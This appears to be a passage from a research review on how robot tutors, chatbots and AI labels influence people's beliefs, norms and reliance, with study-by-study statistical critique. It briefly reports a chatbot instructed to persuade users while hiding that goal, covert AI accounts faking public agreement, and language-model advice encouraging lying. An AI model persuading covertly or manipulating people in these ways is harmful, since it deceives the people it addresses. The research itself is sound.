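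Tsuchiya and Baba also gave three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone. In a check, people were more inclined to think that these advisers had their own intentions, so the design raised perceived agency as well as humanlikeness. Participants switched to the humanlike panel's majority about as often as to the plain panel's. Averaged over the three tasks, the difference was about 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −5 to 10). This is what one would expect if the conformity was informational. The comparison is weaker because the researchers recruited the humanlike group later instead of randomly assigning people to the panels.

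A chatbot can also influence people by changing its own stated view. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 adults discuss healthy eating with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. In some conditions, a second chatbot, openly labelled "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'", listened alongside the participant and expressed doubts. Participants' attitudes changed more when Yuu began to agree halfway through, and most when they had also chatted with Yuu beforehand. Their attitudes changed less when Yuu continued to disagree. Participants may have treated Yuu as a peer, or they may simply have found its reasons for agreeing persuasive.

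### Does one system count as several opinions?

Whether it is sensible to follow a group of chatbots depends on how independent they are. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the arithmetic for yes-or-no questions. If *K* independent advisers are each right with probability *p*, and all of them agree, the probability that they are right is

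*p*ᴷ / (*p*ᴷ + (1 − *p*)ᴷ).

If advisers choose independently between two answers and each is right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time with three advisers and 99% with five. Three copies of one system that always give the same answer are still right only 70% of the time. If the three copies share an answer half the time and otherwise decide independently, a unanimous answer is right about 76% of the time. So several instances of one system should count as more than one opinion only to the extent that their errors differ. Similarly, *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises doctors to count a second AI agent's agreement as a second opinion only if that agent has gone back to the scan or notes and added something.

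It is less clear that people make this adjustment. Song and colleagues think their participants perceived several chatbots as one system repeating itself, but they infer this from earlier research on how people see AI and did not ask the participants. Some of Lee and Lee's participants suspected coordination when the chatbots sounded scripted, and held to their own positions. Yet on factual questions, a majority of chatbots running on one model influenced people most. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which people often treated related signals as independent. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had better grounds for following a unanimous panel, because its members were different models that often disagreed.

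Independence matters less for normative conformity. If three sisters share an opinion because they grew up together, their agreement is weak evidence that it is true, but a guest who disagrees still faces three disapproving people. Three chatbots running on one model are more like one speaker using three names. Someone who saw them that way would have no reason to feel more pressure from three than from one. Song and colleagues' participants did feel more pressure from three, so some of them seem to have responded to the number of speakers on the screen. Adding speakers costs almost nothing, including for anyone who uses covert AI accounts to simulate public agreement.

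### Public and private answers

Asch's participants usually resisted the group when they could write their answers privately. Many of those who agreed aloud had therefore complied without changing their minds. A child who repeats a robot's answer may be doing the same, and Vollmer and colleagues did not ask the children to judge the lines again after the robots had gone. If the children had still given the robots' answers then, the robots would have changed what they believed, though only about a fact rather than a norm.

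The chatbot experiments are stronger in this respect. Song and colleagues' participants gave their final opinions in a questionnaire after the conversations, so they were less likely to be answering just to be agreeable. But they answered within the same session, and a changed opinion about video games is a personal belief rather than a norm. Song and colleagues suggest that the chatbots created a social norm among themselves, because each stated its own opinion ("I think self-driving cars are good") and the others echoed it. To show that participants had learned this norm, the researchers would have needed to ask them what the group expected of its members and whether they considered themselves members.

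*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer to studying a convention. Groups of people and language models talked in pairs over 40 rounds and gradually settled on shared descriptions. People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took for an AI, although this reluctance shrank when AI agents made up a large share of the group. The reluctance may not show that people learn conventions less readily from machines, because participants were guessing which partners were AI. They may have guessed "AI" because a description sounded odd, which would also have made them less willing to use it.

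## Studies of robot and AI tutors

Pupils often learn more from a lesson than the subject being taught. An arithmetic lesson may teach a girl to divide and also lead her to think that people should try a hard problem before asking for help, or that people like her don't become engineers. Researchers who build robot tutors and on-screen teachers usually measure what pupils know afterwards. Some have also measured persistence, curiosity or beliefs about who belongs in a field, which are closer to norms.

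### Vocabulary and prime numbers

Vogt and colleagues (2019), in *Second Language Tutoring using Social Robots*, taught 34 English words to Dutch five- and six-year-olds in seven one-to-one lessons, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Two groups learned from a Nao robot and a tablet, and in one of them the robot also acted out each word, for instance by swinging its arms for "running". A third group used only the tablet, which played the robot's voice while the robot lay hidden in a bag. A control group only danced with the robot.

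The table shows how many of the words the children could translate into Dutch. It covers 192 children, although the published version counts 194.

| Group | Before the lessons | Within two days of the last | Two to five weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that acted out words, with tablet | 3.38 | 7.47 | 8.15 |
| Robot that did not, with tablet | 3.59 | 7.83 | 8.02 |
| Tablet alone | 3.91 | 7.70 | 8.42 |
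| Dancing only | 2.81 | 3.81 | 4.34 |

The lessons worked, but the robot's presence made no detectable difference. At the last test, participants in the two robot groups knew an average of 0.3 fewer words than those in the tablet group (95% confidence interval about −1.9 to 1.3). If the robot helped, it probably added no more than about one word.

The researchers varied humanlikeness by adding or removing a body and its gestures, and kept the message the same. This may not have changed perceived agency much. All the children had met the robot about a week earlier, when the researchers introduced it as Robin, a peer who would learn English with them. Children in the tablet group then heard Robin's voice in every lesson, so some may have felt that Robin was still teaching them.

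Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2015) argue in *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* that a robot can also be too sociable to teach well. They divided 45 children aged seven and eight into four groups and taught three of the groups to recognise prime numbers on a touchscreen. Twelve children had a social robot modelled on a human tutor. It used the child's name, looked back when the child looked at it, and gave extra practice on the child's weak points. Eleven had an asocial robot that looked away, repeated the same few phrases and waved at the wrong moments. Eleven took the lesson from the screen alone, and the other eleven practised division without any lessons.

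The average score on 12 questions rose from 6.27 to 8.45 with the asocial robot, from 5.83 to 7.17 with the social one, and from 5.91 to 7.36 with the screen. Only the asocial robot's gain was statistically significant, and Kennedy and colleagues concluded that this robot had led to greater learning. But they did not test the difference between the two robots' gains. That difference is about 0.8 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.6 to 3.3, so the experiment does not show that either robot taught better.

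The children's behaviour differed more clearly. During the lesson on primes, when the examples were on the screen, they looked at the social robot for 27 seconds per minute and at the asocial robot for 17. The social robot may have distracted them. Although the experimenters had said several times that the robot was a teacher, only 17% of the children with the social robot agreed afterwards that it was like one, compared with 64% of those with the asocial robot. The children with the social robot consistently called it a friend.

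Kennedy and colleagues tested only mathematics, but whether children see a robot as a friend or a teacher could matter more for learning norms. A friend is more likely than a teacher to belong to the group whose approval a child cares about, so a robot that distracts children from learning about prime numbers might still be good at passing on norms.

Kennedy's later thesis, *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children* (2017), found that children generally do learn more when a robot uses more of the signals teachers use to convey closeness, such as eye contact, but the signals also have to fit together. The effect of a robot's social behaviour may also depend on the pupil. Konijn reports that pupils who were below average in multiplication gained more from a neutral robot than from a more social one.

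### Human and artificial teachers

*Body Knowledge and Emotion Recognition in Preschool Children*, by Araguas, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), compares a robot with a person. Sixty-two French children aged three to six sat opposite either a woman or a Nao robot that spoke with a woman's recorded voice. They pointed to parts of the body, named them, copied sequences of movements, and recognised emotions in pictures and postures. Children did not do significantly better with either partner on any of seven measures. They improved more with age at copying sequences when the woman demonstrated, but one such result in seven could easily be chance.

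The title calls the woman and the robot tutors, but neither taught the children anything or told them whether they were right, and the researchers describe no pretest. The experiment therefore shows that preschoolers perform about as well for a robot as for a person, but not that they learn as much from it. The woman also wore a face mask because of COVID-19 and stayed as neutral as she could, which would have reduced any advantage she had over the robot. A sample of this size would usually miss a small difference.

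Children may learn more when a human actually teaches them. In *Heart vs Hard Drive*, Kennedy, Baxter and colleagues found that children learned more mathematics from a human than from a social robot.

Zhao, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found no such gap among college students in *Role of Race and Gender of Pedagogical Agents in Multimedia Learning*. Students watched a video lesson on chemical bonds taught by a woman or by one of six animated characters that the researchers had modelled on her, varying race and gender. Students remembered and applied the material about equally well in either case, but felt a stronger social connection with the real woman. A weaker bond with a teacher therefore need not mean learning less chemistry, but it could still mean caring less about what the teacher expects, which the study did not test.

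### A robot that praises effort

A growth mindset is the belief that success comes from effort rather than fixed talent. *Growing Growth Mindset with a Social Robot Peer* (Park, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues, 2017) tested whether children could pick up this belief from a robot playmate. Forty children aged five to nine took turns solving picture puzzles with Tega, a plush robot. With half of them, Tega chose harder puzzles than the child had and said things like "I'm not afraid of a challenge. I like it!" With the others, it chose puzzles no harder than the child's and made neutral remarks.

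Before and after the game, the children heard ten pairs of statements from two cartoon siblings and chose the sibling more like themselves. For example, one sibling might like school because they were good at it, and the other because they were getting better at it. After the game, children who had played with the growth-mindset robot chose an average of 8.06 growth statements, while the other children chose 6.59. Almost half of that gap existed before the game, when the averages were 7.63 and 6.94. The first group's average rose by about 0.4 and the second's fell by about as much, and the difference between these changes was only just significant (p = 0.045). Seven of the 40 children did not complete both tests, some because they refused. If less persistent children were more likely to refuse, the averages leave out the children most relevant to this question.

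Park and colleagues also gave each child a difficult puzzle with no time limit and recorded the time between moves. Children with the neutral robot slowed down slightly, while those with the growth-mindset robot kept a steady pace on average. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 1.4. However, the growth-mindset robot was still beside the children, telling them how hard they were working, so they may have been complying with its encouragement and may give up more easily when alone.

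None of the statements in the mindset test came from Tega's script, so the children were not simply repeating its words. But both groups had the same robot, so humanlikeness did not vary. The researchers changed which puzzles the robot chose, what it said about effort, and how excited it acted all at once, so the children may have been influenced by its example or by its praise. Psychologists had already found that people can foster a growth mindset by praising children's effort. Park and colleagues also describe an online game that encouraged this mindset by awarding "brain points" for effort and strategy, which suggests that a machine may not need to resemble a playmate to have this effect.

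### Catching curiosity

*Can Children Catch Curiosity from a Social Robot?* (Gordon, Breazeal and Engel, 2015) used a similar design. Children played an educational tablet game with a robot that the researchers presented as a younger peer, and the robot either showed curiosity or did not. Children who played with the curious robot scored higher afterwards on some measures of curiosity but not others.

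The robots again differed in behaviour, not humanlikeness. The mixed result may mean that children pick up one kind of curiosity, such as exploring a new object, without picking up another, such as asking questions. It could also be due to chance, because the more measures researchers take, the more likely it is that at least one will show a difference by chance alone.

According to Ceha (2019), Gordon and colleagues also tested a curious character on the tablet, with no robot. This comparison is more useful for studying perceived agency because it keeps the curious behaviour and removes the body, but children can see a cartoon character as an agent too. A closer test would compare two curious robots when children believed that only one of them really wanted to know things.

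Ceha also describes a study by Masahiro Shiomi and colleagues, who gave schoolchildren a robot that encouraged them to ask it about science. The children who asked it questions were more likely to be curious afterwards. But curious children ask more questions anyway, so the robot may not have made them more curious.

### Who becomes an engineer

In the 2000s, Amy Baylor, Ashby Plant, Rinat Rosenberg-Kima and their colleagues used animated on-screen characters to change young women's beliefs about engineering. Their work comes closest to studying norms, because a belief about what kind of people become engineers is a belief about a group.

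Early studies looked at appearance. In *Pedagogical agents as social models for engineering*, Baylor and Plant (2005) showed 79 female students characters that differed only in age, gender, attractiveness and "coolness". The students chose the one most like themselves, the one most like an engineer, and the one they would most like to learn from. In *Interface Agents as Social Models*, Baylor, Rosenberg-Kima and Plant (2006) had female students interact with such characters. The students thought better of engineers after meeting a female character, but found engineering more useful and engaging after meeting a male one.

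These two effects may have different causes. The young woman on the screen looks like an example of a female engineer. The man fits the usual picture of an engineer, so students may have seen him as the better authority on the work's value. In Bicchieri's account of norms, the woman would influence students as a member of the group and the man as an informant about it.

Rosenberg-Kima, Baylor and colleagues (2008), in *Interface Agents as Social Models for Female Students*, varied humanlikeness more directly by having some young women interact with a visible character and others with only a human voice. Those who saw a character reported more interest in engineering, more confidence in their own ability, and a stronger belief that engineering is useful. In a second experiment, characters who resembled the participants tended to work best.

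The first result probably arose because the cartoon's face held the students' attention or showed them that a young woman was speaking about engineering. Perceived agency is a less likely explanation. A human voice belongs to somebody who, unlike a cartoon, has a mind, so the voice might have done just as well if perceived agency had been decisive.

Rosenberg-Kima, Plant and colleagues (2010), in *The influence of computer-based model's race and gender on female students' attitudes*, had 80 Black and 39 White women listen to a character encourage them to pursue engineering. The character was a Black or White man or woman. Characters who matched the student's race and gender tended to work best. But Black students were influenced more by the White man than by the White woman, who shared their gender, so resemblance does not fully explain the characters' influence. Only about 20 Black and 10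 White students met each character, so comparisons between individual characters within each group are uncertain.

In Plant, Baylor and colleagues' *Changing Middle-School Students' Attitudes and Performance Regarding Engineering with Computer-based Social Models* (2009), pupils interacted with a female character, a male character or none. Pupils who had the female character were more interested in engineering, more confident and better at mathematics than those who had none. Boys benefited as well as girls, and the boys also held weaker stereotypes. However, the pupils without a character also missed the extra attention and encouragement.

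The animated woman in these experiments is not an engineer, so her existence is no evidence that women become engineers. Students may still have learned from her by taking her as a sign that whoever made the lesson thought women belonged in engineering, as they might from a poster of a woman in a hard hat. Comparing her with a poster or printed letter that used the same words would show whether she needed to seem like an agent.

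### Novelty, attention and who gives the test

Most pupils in these experiments had little experience of robots. Novelty may make pupils attend to whatever the robot says, or it may make them watch the robot and miss the lesson. Vogt and colleagues spread their lessons over seven sessions partly for this reason. They describe an earlier two-week school trial in which most children lost interest in the robot. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that their social robot might teach better once children are used to it.

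Attitudes need to be tested over a longer period than vocabulary. Vogt and colleagues tested vocabulary weeks after the lessons, but Park and colleagues measured mindset and persistence in the same session as the game. A child's answers just after an hour of praise for effort may reflect the child's mood more than a lasting belief.

The way children are tested can also let the robot influence the results. In Park and colleagues' experiment, children took the mindset test on the tablet they had used for the game, and the measure of persistence came from the game itself. They may have worked out what the robot liked and tried to please it. In Vogt and colleagues' trial, a researcher, not the robot, gave the later tests, using a laptop to play the recorded words, though the children may still have wanted to please an adult. A classroom teacher who did not know which robot each child had met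 could measure attitudes better by recording, some weeks later, how long each child worked at a hard problem.

### From attitudes to rules

A growth mindset, even a lasting one, is a belief about ability rather than a norm about whether pupils in the class do, or ought to, keep trying. Park and colleagues asked the children which statements described themselves, not what they expected of anyone else.

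Children may accept facts from a robot more readily than rules. *Honest machines?* (2024), a review of children's trust in technology, cites a 2021 study by Fong and colleagues in which children seemed to prioritize a human's normative instructions over a robot's. An adult's authority could explain this just as well as perceived agency. The review also cites evidence that children sometimes give social information more normative weight when they see it on a screen than live. One proposed explanation is that children now have long, one-sided relationships with characters on screens. If so, tablets are not a neutral comparison for robots, though researchers often treat them as one.

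Researchers can use tutors that run on language models to separate these influences. They can change a tutor's name, voice or face without building another robot, and can follow the same pupils for a whole school year, by which time the novelty should have worn off. For example, a tutor could tell two classes to attempt every problem before asking for a hint, using a name, a face and a warm voice in one class and only plain text in the other. A teacher could later set problems on paper, see which pupils try them before asking for help, and ask the pupils what they think of classmates who don't.

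A language model writes each reply afresh, so one with a friendly persona may also explain more, praise more or give hints sooner. Classes taught with and without the persona would then get different lessons. Researchers could write the explanations in advance and let the model choose among them. But the tutor would then respond less closely to what each pupil says, and that responsiveness may be much of what makes it seem like an agent.

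## Adult experiments that change only what people are told about the source

Label experiments vary only the description of the source, which avoids the problem that a tutor's persona may also change the lesson. In some, the messages are not identical, but one language model writes them all under the same instructions. If people learn more under one description, the cause is a belief about the source, not its voice, its face or the quality of its reasons. Most of these experiments compare a source described as an AI with one described as human.

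### What a label changes

A label affects more than perceived agency. Someone who hears that advice comes from a human doctor may also expect the source to have medical training, a wish to help and a licence that could be lost over bad advice. They may assume that an AI has read more than any doctor and has nothing to gain. If the two labels work equally well, perceived agency may make no difference, or its benefit to the human source may be roughly offset by the AI's reputation for knowledge.

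How much expertise people presume a source has depends on the topic. In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, people guessed whether an AI or a human had written an impression of someone's behaviour. They thought an AI was less likely to have written judgements about morality than judgements about competence. Labelling advice as human may therefore increase its presumed expertise more when the advice is moral than when it is technical.

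What people believe about a source's motives can greatly change how much it persuades them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, using GPT-5.6-terra, a model current in July 2026. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot carried no notice, and by 13.1 when a prominent notice said that it was an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% of people knew it was an AI anyway, so the notice had little chance to matter. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that goal, support rose by only 6.3 points. The quoted instructions revealed a campaign's motive without telling people anything new about whether the chatbot had a mind. Similarly, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*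 found that warning people about a model's political bias made it less persuasive. Labelling a source as human could likewise raise or lower its influence, depending on whether people imagine a neutral person or a partisan one.

### Arguments and evidence

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Those who reported none described another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The 955 people in the analysis rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100, then had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which argued against the belief with facts and evidence. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and the rest they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model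 wrote in a humanlike or neutral tone.

Confidence fell in every group, by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs (95% confidence interval for the difference, 2.75 to 7.48 points). Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference, alone or in combination (all p > 0.25).

The study could still have missed a sizeable effect. The labels split the sample roughly in half, as the two kinds of belief did, so the estimate of the label's effect should have a similar margin of error, about 2.4 points. With a p-value above 0.25, that puts the label's effect within about 4 points in either direction. The average drop was under 8 points, so one label could have been more than 1.5 times as effective as the other. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 3.4 points, but would usually have missed one of 2 points.

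Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, a measure of how much better one model predicts the data than another. It favours a model without the label or the tone by about 518,000 to one. The evidence against each term could be much weaker than that, because the simpler model leaves out six terms at once, and odds of about nine to one against each would be enough to produce the total.

Not everyone believed the "expert" label. When answering a question at the end, 45% of those who received it wrote as though their partner had been human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If the rest were split in the same way, about two in three believed their partner was human, and the effect of that belief could be 50% larger than the effect of the label, up to about 6 points. People with the "expert" label were also more likely to drop out (47.5% against 42.7%), but the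 result was the same when the researchers counted dropouts as unpersuaded. The label did change how people wrote, since those who thought they were talking to an AI used a smaller vocabulary.

Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result does not mean the source never matters. A later experiment supports this. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had American and British adults with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines debate a conspiracy theory about the disease with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. Some believed that their partner was an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers expected the AI label to work better, but confidence in the theory fell by 7 points under that label and by 13 under the human ones,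 a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2).

Perceived agency does not seem to explain the human advantage. People with the AI label rated statements such as "The AI could have chosen not to respond in this way," and their ratings were almost uncorrelated with how far they changed their minds (a correlation of 0.02 among 185 people). People rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this difference statistically accounted for about 3.9 points of the 5.9-point advantage. But they gave these ratings after the debate, so some may have called their partner neutral because it had persuaded them.

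The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, because they doubted that their partner was human, but excluded nobody from the AI-label group for a similar reason. If those 87 were included and had not changed their minds at all, the average drop under the human labels would be just under 9 points, and the gap less than 2. The excluded people resembled the others in initial belief, age and education, but they may have been harder to persuade. The chatbot also wrote in the same blunt, humanlike style under both labels, which may have seemed odd from an AI.

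The two experiments do not necessarily conflict, since both are compatible with a human advantage of about 3 points. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their experiment found a larger advantage because people may pay closer attention to the source when their own health is at stake, and may have grown warier of chatbots.

People's ratings of a source can also differ from how much it persuades them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people trusted the same comments more when they were labeled as human than when they were labeled as AI. If they had changed their minds equally under both labels, as people did in the experiment with GPT-4o, trust ratings alone would have exaggerated the label's importance.

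### Moral advice

Moral advice may give readers less to check than an argument about evidence does. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the first, a person can switch the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

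In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether such a sacrifice would be right. It sometimes argued for and sometimes against. American adults then read one of its answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor", and gave their own judgement. The analysis included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was.

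In the bridge version, 72% of participants thought it right to push the stranger when the moral adviser recommended it, and 17% when the adviser opposed it. With ChatGPT as the source, the figures were 63% and 25%. The adviser therefore shifted answers by 55 points and ChatGPT by 38, a difference of 17 points (p = 0.054). Assuming groups of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 35 points. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl nevertheless call the two effects almost the same. In the switch version, the effects did not differ significantly (p = 0.62).

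Many participants did not notice the advice's influence. Although 80% said they would have judged the same way without it, the judgements they said they would have made still depended heavily on which advice they had read. They saw more influence on others, estimating that only 67% of the other participants would have judged the same way without advice. This suggests that many had adopted the advice as their own view rather than merely complying with it. But they answered within minutes, and may have wanted to appear consistent. The view they adopted was also a personal opinion about right and wrong, not a belief about what any group expects.

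Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, in two studies totaling 1,925 people. Advice had less influence on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

### Permission to break a rule

A source can also encourage people to break a norm they already hold. In Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result, knowing that a higher number could earn them more money. Honest reports would average 3.5. Most participants first read advice encouraging either honesty or lying, written either by other people or by GPT-J, a small language model from 2021. Some participants knew which source their advice came from, and others knew only that the two were equally likely.

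People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some of them were already lying. When people did not know the source, advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 if GPT-J had generated it and 4.58 if a person had written it. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference, whether it came from GPT-J or a person.

Naming the source hardly changed this. After advice to lie, people who knew it came from an AI reported an average of 4.61, and those who knew it came from a person reported about 4.58. With around 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.3 to 0.3. The advice raised reports by only about 0.6, so one source could still have been noticeably more corrupting than the other. The result is more striking because people were told that the algorithm produced text by predicting the next word, much as a smartphone does, which hardly suggests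 something with intentions of its own.

An excuse may not need to come from an agent. Participants assigned about the same share of responsibility for their report to an AI adviser as to a human one, 28 and 27 on a scale from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's). If they wanted the money and needed only a reason to take it, either adviser could provide one. This would also explain why advice to be honest failed, since it gave them nothing they wanted.

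Leib and colleagues also measured norms, which few label experiments do. Among participants who knew the source, those who had read advice to lie rated over-reporting as more common (a descriptive norm) than those who had read advice to be honest (76 against 67 out of 100). They also rated it as more appropriate (34 against 26), which the researchers define as an injunctive norm. Neither effect depended significantly on whether the adviser was an AI.

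The researchers had seen reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Norms come from people, so a person's advice might be the better sign of what people accept. But one person's advice reflects one opinion, while advice from an AI trained on millions of pages might seem to reflect many. In Bicchieri's account, the person is a member of the group, while the AI is a well-informed source about it. These two advantages could have cancelled out.

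The norm results are also imprecise. The effect on appropriateness was only 8 points, and the interval for how much it differed by source runs from about −13 to 4 points. Participants answered these questions after reporting their die roll, so those who had just lied may have told themselves that everyone does it.

### Answers without reasons

The source mattered much more in Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants glimpsed 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw an answer from either other people or a neural network trained to classify images, with no explanation, and could change their own. The researchers told half the participants the wrong source.

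Exactly half the sets of faces were more sad, but the classifier called about 65% of them more sad, and the people whose answers the researchers used called about 55% more sad. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the source disagreed, and how much their first answers, given before they saw the source's, shifted towards "more sad". Each row covers 50 people.

| Actual source | Described as | Changed answer after disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
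|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Human | 11.3% | 0.9 points |

Describing the source as an AI about doubled how often people changed their answers to match the classifier's, and nearly tripled how often they did so when the answers came from people. The label had a weaker effect on what they learned. Their first answers depended mainly on how biased the source actually was. The AI label made the bias in those answers grow faster over the session, but its average effect on them was not significant. Counting only changed answers would have overstated how much the label affected learning.

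The label also had the opposite effect from the one we would expect if perceived agency increased influence. Another person had less influence than a classifier, despite being more obviously an agent. Presumed competence is the likelier explanation, since participants heard that the algorithm had been trained for this task, while another participant was probably no better at it than they were.

### A bare "ought"

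Since the label mattered so much for answers without reasons, it might also matter more when people are told what they should do without an argument than when they are told the same thing with one. An argument can persuade people no matter who makes it, but someone who hears only "you should not" has to rely more on the speaker.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested almost exactly this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. In May 2023 they gave 1,269 American adults the bridge problem together with one of ChatGPT's answers from December 2022. For some participants, they removed the reasons and kept only the recommendation. As before, they attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The table shows how many participants thought it right to push the stranger.

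| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| Moral adviser, no reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, no reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Advice without reasons was as influential as advice with reasons, and its influence did not depend more on the source. The adviser's lead over ChatGPT was 14 points with reasons and 5 points without them, although one would expect the lead to be larger without reasons. This difference could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with the lead being anywhere from about 28 points smaller to about 10 points larger without reasons.

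Krügel and colleagues found no significant difference among the four groups for advice in either direction, but their tests did not directly compare the shifts produced by the two sources. Averaged over both forms of advice, the shift was about 10 points larger with the moral adviser, with an interval of roughly 0 to 19. Together with the 17-point gap in their earlier experiment, this suggests that the moral adviser may have had a small advantage in this dilemma. Any such advantage need not come from perceived agency, because the title "moral advisor" also implies expertise.

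Participants rated ChatGPT lower than the adviser for moral authority, but those who followed the advice found the same words more plausible when they were attributed to ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing an unpleasant choice accept any advice that makes it easier, then look for a justification, crediting the reasoning if the source lacks authority. Participants may instead have taken the advice as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, in which case its supposed author would not matter either.

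In most of these experiments, people had a reason to accept the message regardless of who sent it. Those debating a conspiracy theory received evidence, those facing the trolley problem got a way out of a dilemma, and those rolling a die got an excuse to take more money. In the face task, the only reason to accept the message was the source's presumed skill, and the label had a large effect.

Many conventions resemble the face task in this respect. The rule "Visitors here should bow before entering", for example, comes with no evidence and offers no relief or profit. A newcomer can judge it only by whether the speaker knows the group or belongs to it. None of these experiments tested such a rule. A useful test would give newcomers to an online forum one unexplained rule from the same assistant. The researchers would separately vary whether members had approved what the assistant says and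 whether it decides for itself what to say. A week later, they would ask the newcomers what members expect of one another.

### Machines, tools and companions

Researchers can avoid many of the problems with "human" and "AI" labels by describing every source as an AI and changing only what kind of thing they say an AI is. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, did this with the videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In August 2025, nine months after the study of 470 adults, the researchers showed the videos to 604 other adults who seldom used such models. The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental capacities to the models.

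This time the participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In one answer, for example, Theta said that people can dive at a sunken city and then that the government has banned diving there. The researchers measured reliance by how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's.

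Neither video changed overall reliance on Theta. Participants who saw the companion video agreed with Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who saw no video. The machine video did make people more sensitive to contradictions. Those who saw it agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its inconsistent ones, compared with averages of 85% and 62% across all participants.

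These are two separate effects. If the machine video had worked by making the model seem less like an agent, its viewers should have attributed fewer mental capacities to language models, but their ratings did not change reliably. The companion video raised those ratings without increasing reliance. The machine video explained how a model generates text, so its viewers may have been readier to notice when an answer did not make sense. Their caution did not clearly help in this task, since half of the self-contradictory answers gave the right conclusion. Across all participants, accuracy was 45% with both the self-contradictory and the consistent answers.

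Because the companion video raised ratings only slightly, it may also have been too weak to affect reliance. Viewers who had already worked with Theta gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.4 versus 5.8), so even brief use may weaken the effect of such a message.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether people who attributed more of a mind to language models relied on Theta more. People who gave the models higher ratings for cognitive capacities, such as knowing things and having intelligence, did rely on Theta more. Each extra point went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. Ratings for what the researchers call emotional capacities, which included having intentions and having free will, the two items closest to perceived agency, did not predict reliance. People seem to have relied on Theta when they thought a language model would know the answer, whether or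 not they thought it had intentions.

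## Humanlike design, beliefs about machine minds and trust in automation

Engineers studied how far people trust machines decades before ChatGPT. An operator who trusts an autopilot too much may miss its failures, and one who trusts it too little may switch it off when it would help. Researchers have since asked whether people trust a machine more, or follow its advice more, when it is humanlike or seems to have a mind.

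### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is acting on the machine's output. Trust guides reliance most when a machine is too complex to understand fully, but the two can differ. A lost driver may follow a navigation system without trusting it, and a driver who trusts it may ignore it on a familiar road.

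Lee and See use "misuse" to mean inappropriate reliance on a machine and "disuse" to mean rejection of what it can do. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's actual capabilities. According to *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), neither misuse nor disuse occurs when trust is calibrated.

Humanlike design can change how much people rely on a machine without making them better at judging when to rely on it. Suppose an assistant helps someone with 100 yes-or-no questions. When it answers in text, the user follows 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. A warm, humanlike voice raises both figures by 20 percentage points. The table shows the effect for assistants of different quality.

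| Questions the assistant gets right | User's correct answers, text | User's correct answers, voice | Wrong answers followed, text | Wrong answers followed, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 68 | 12 | 18 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | 52 | 28 | 42 |

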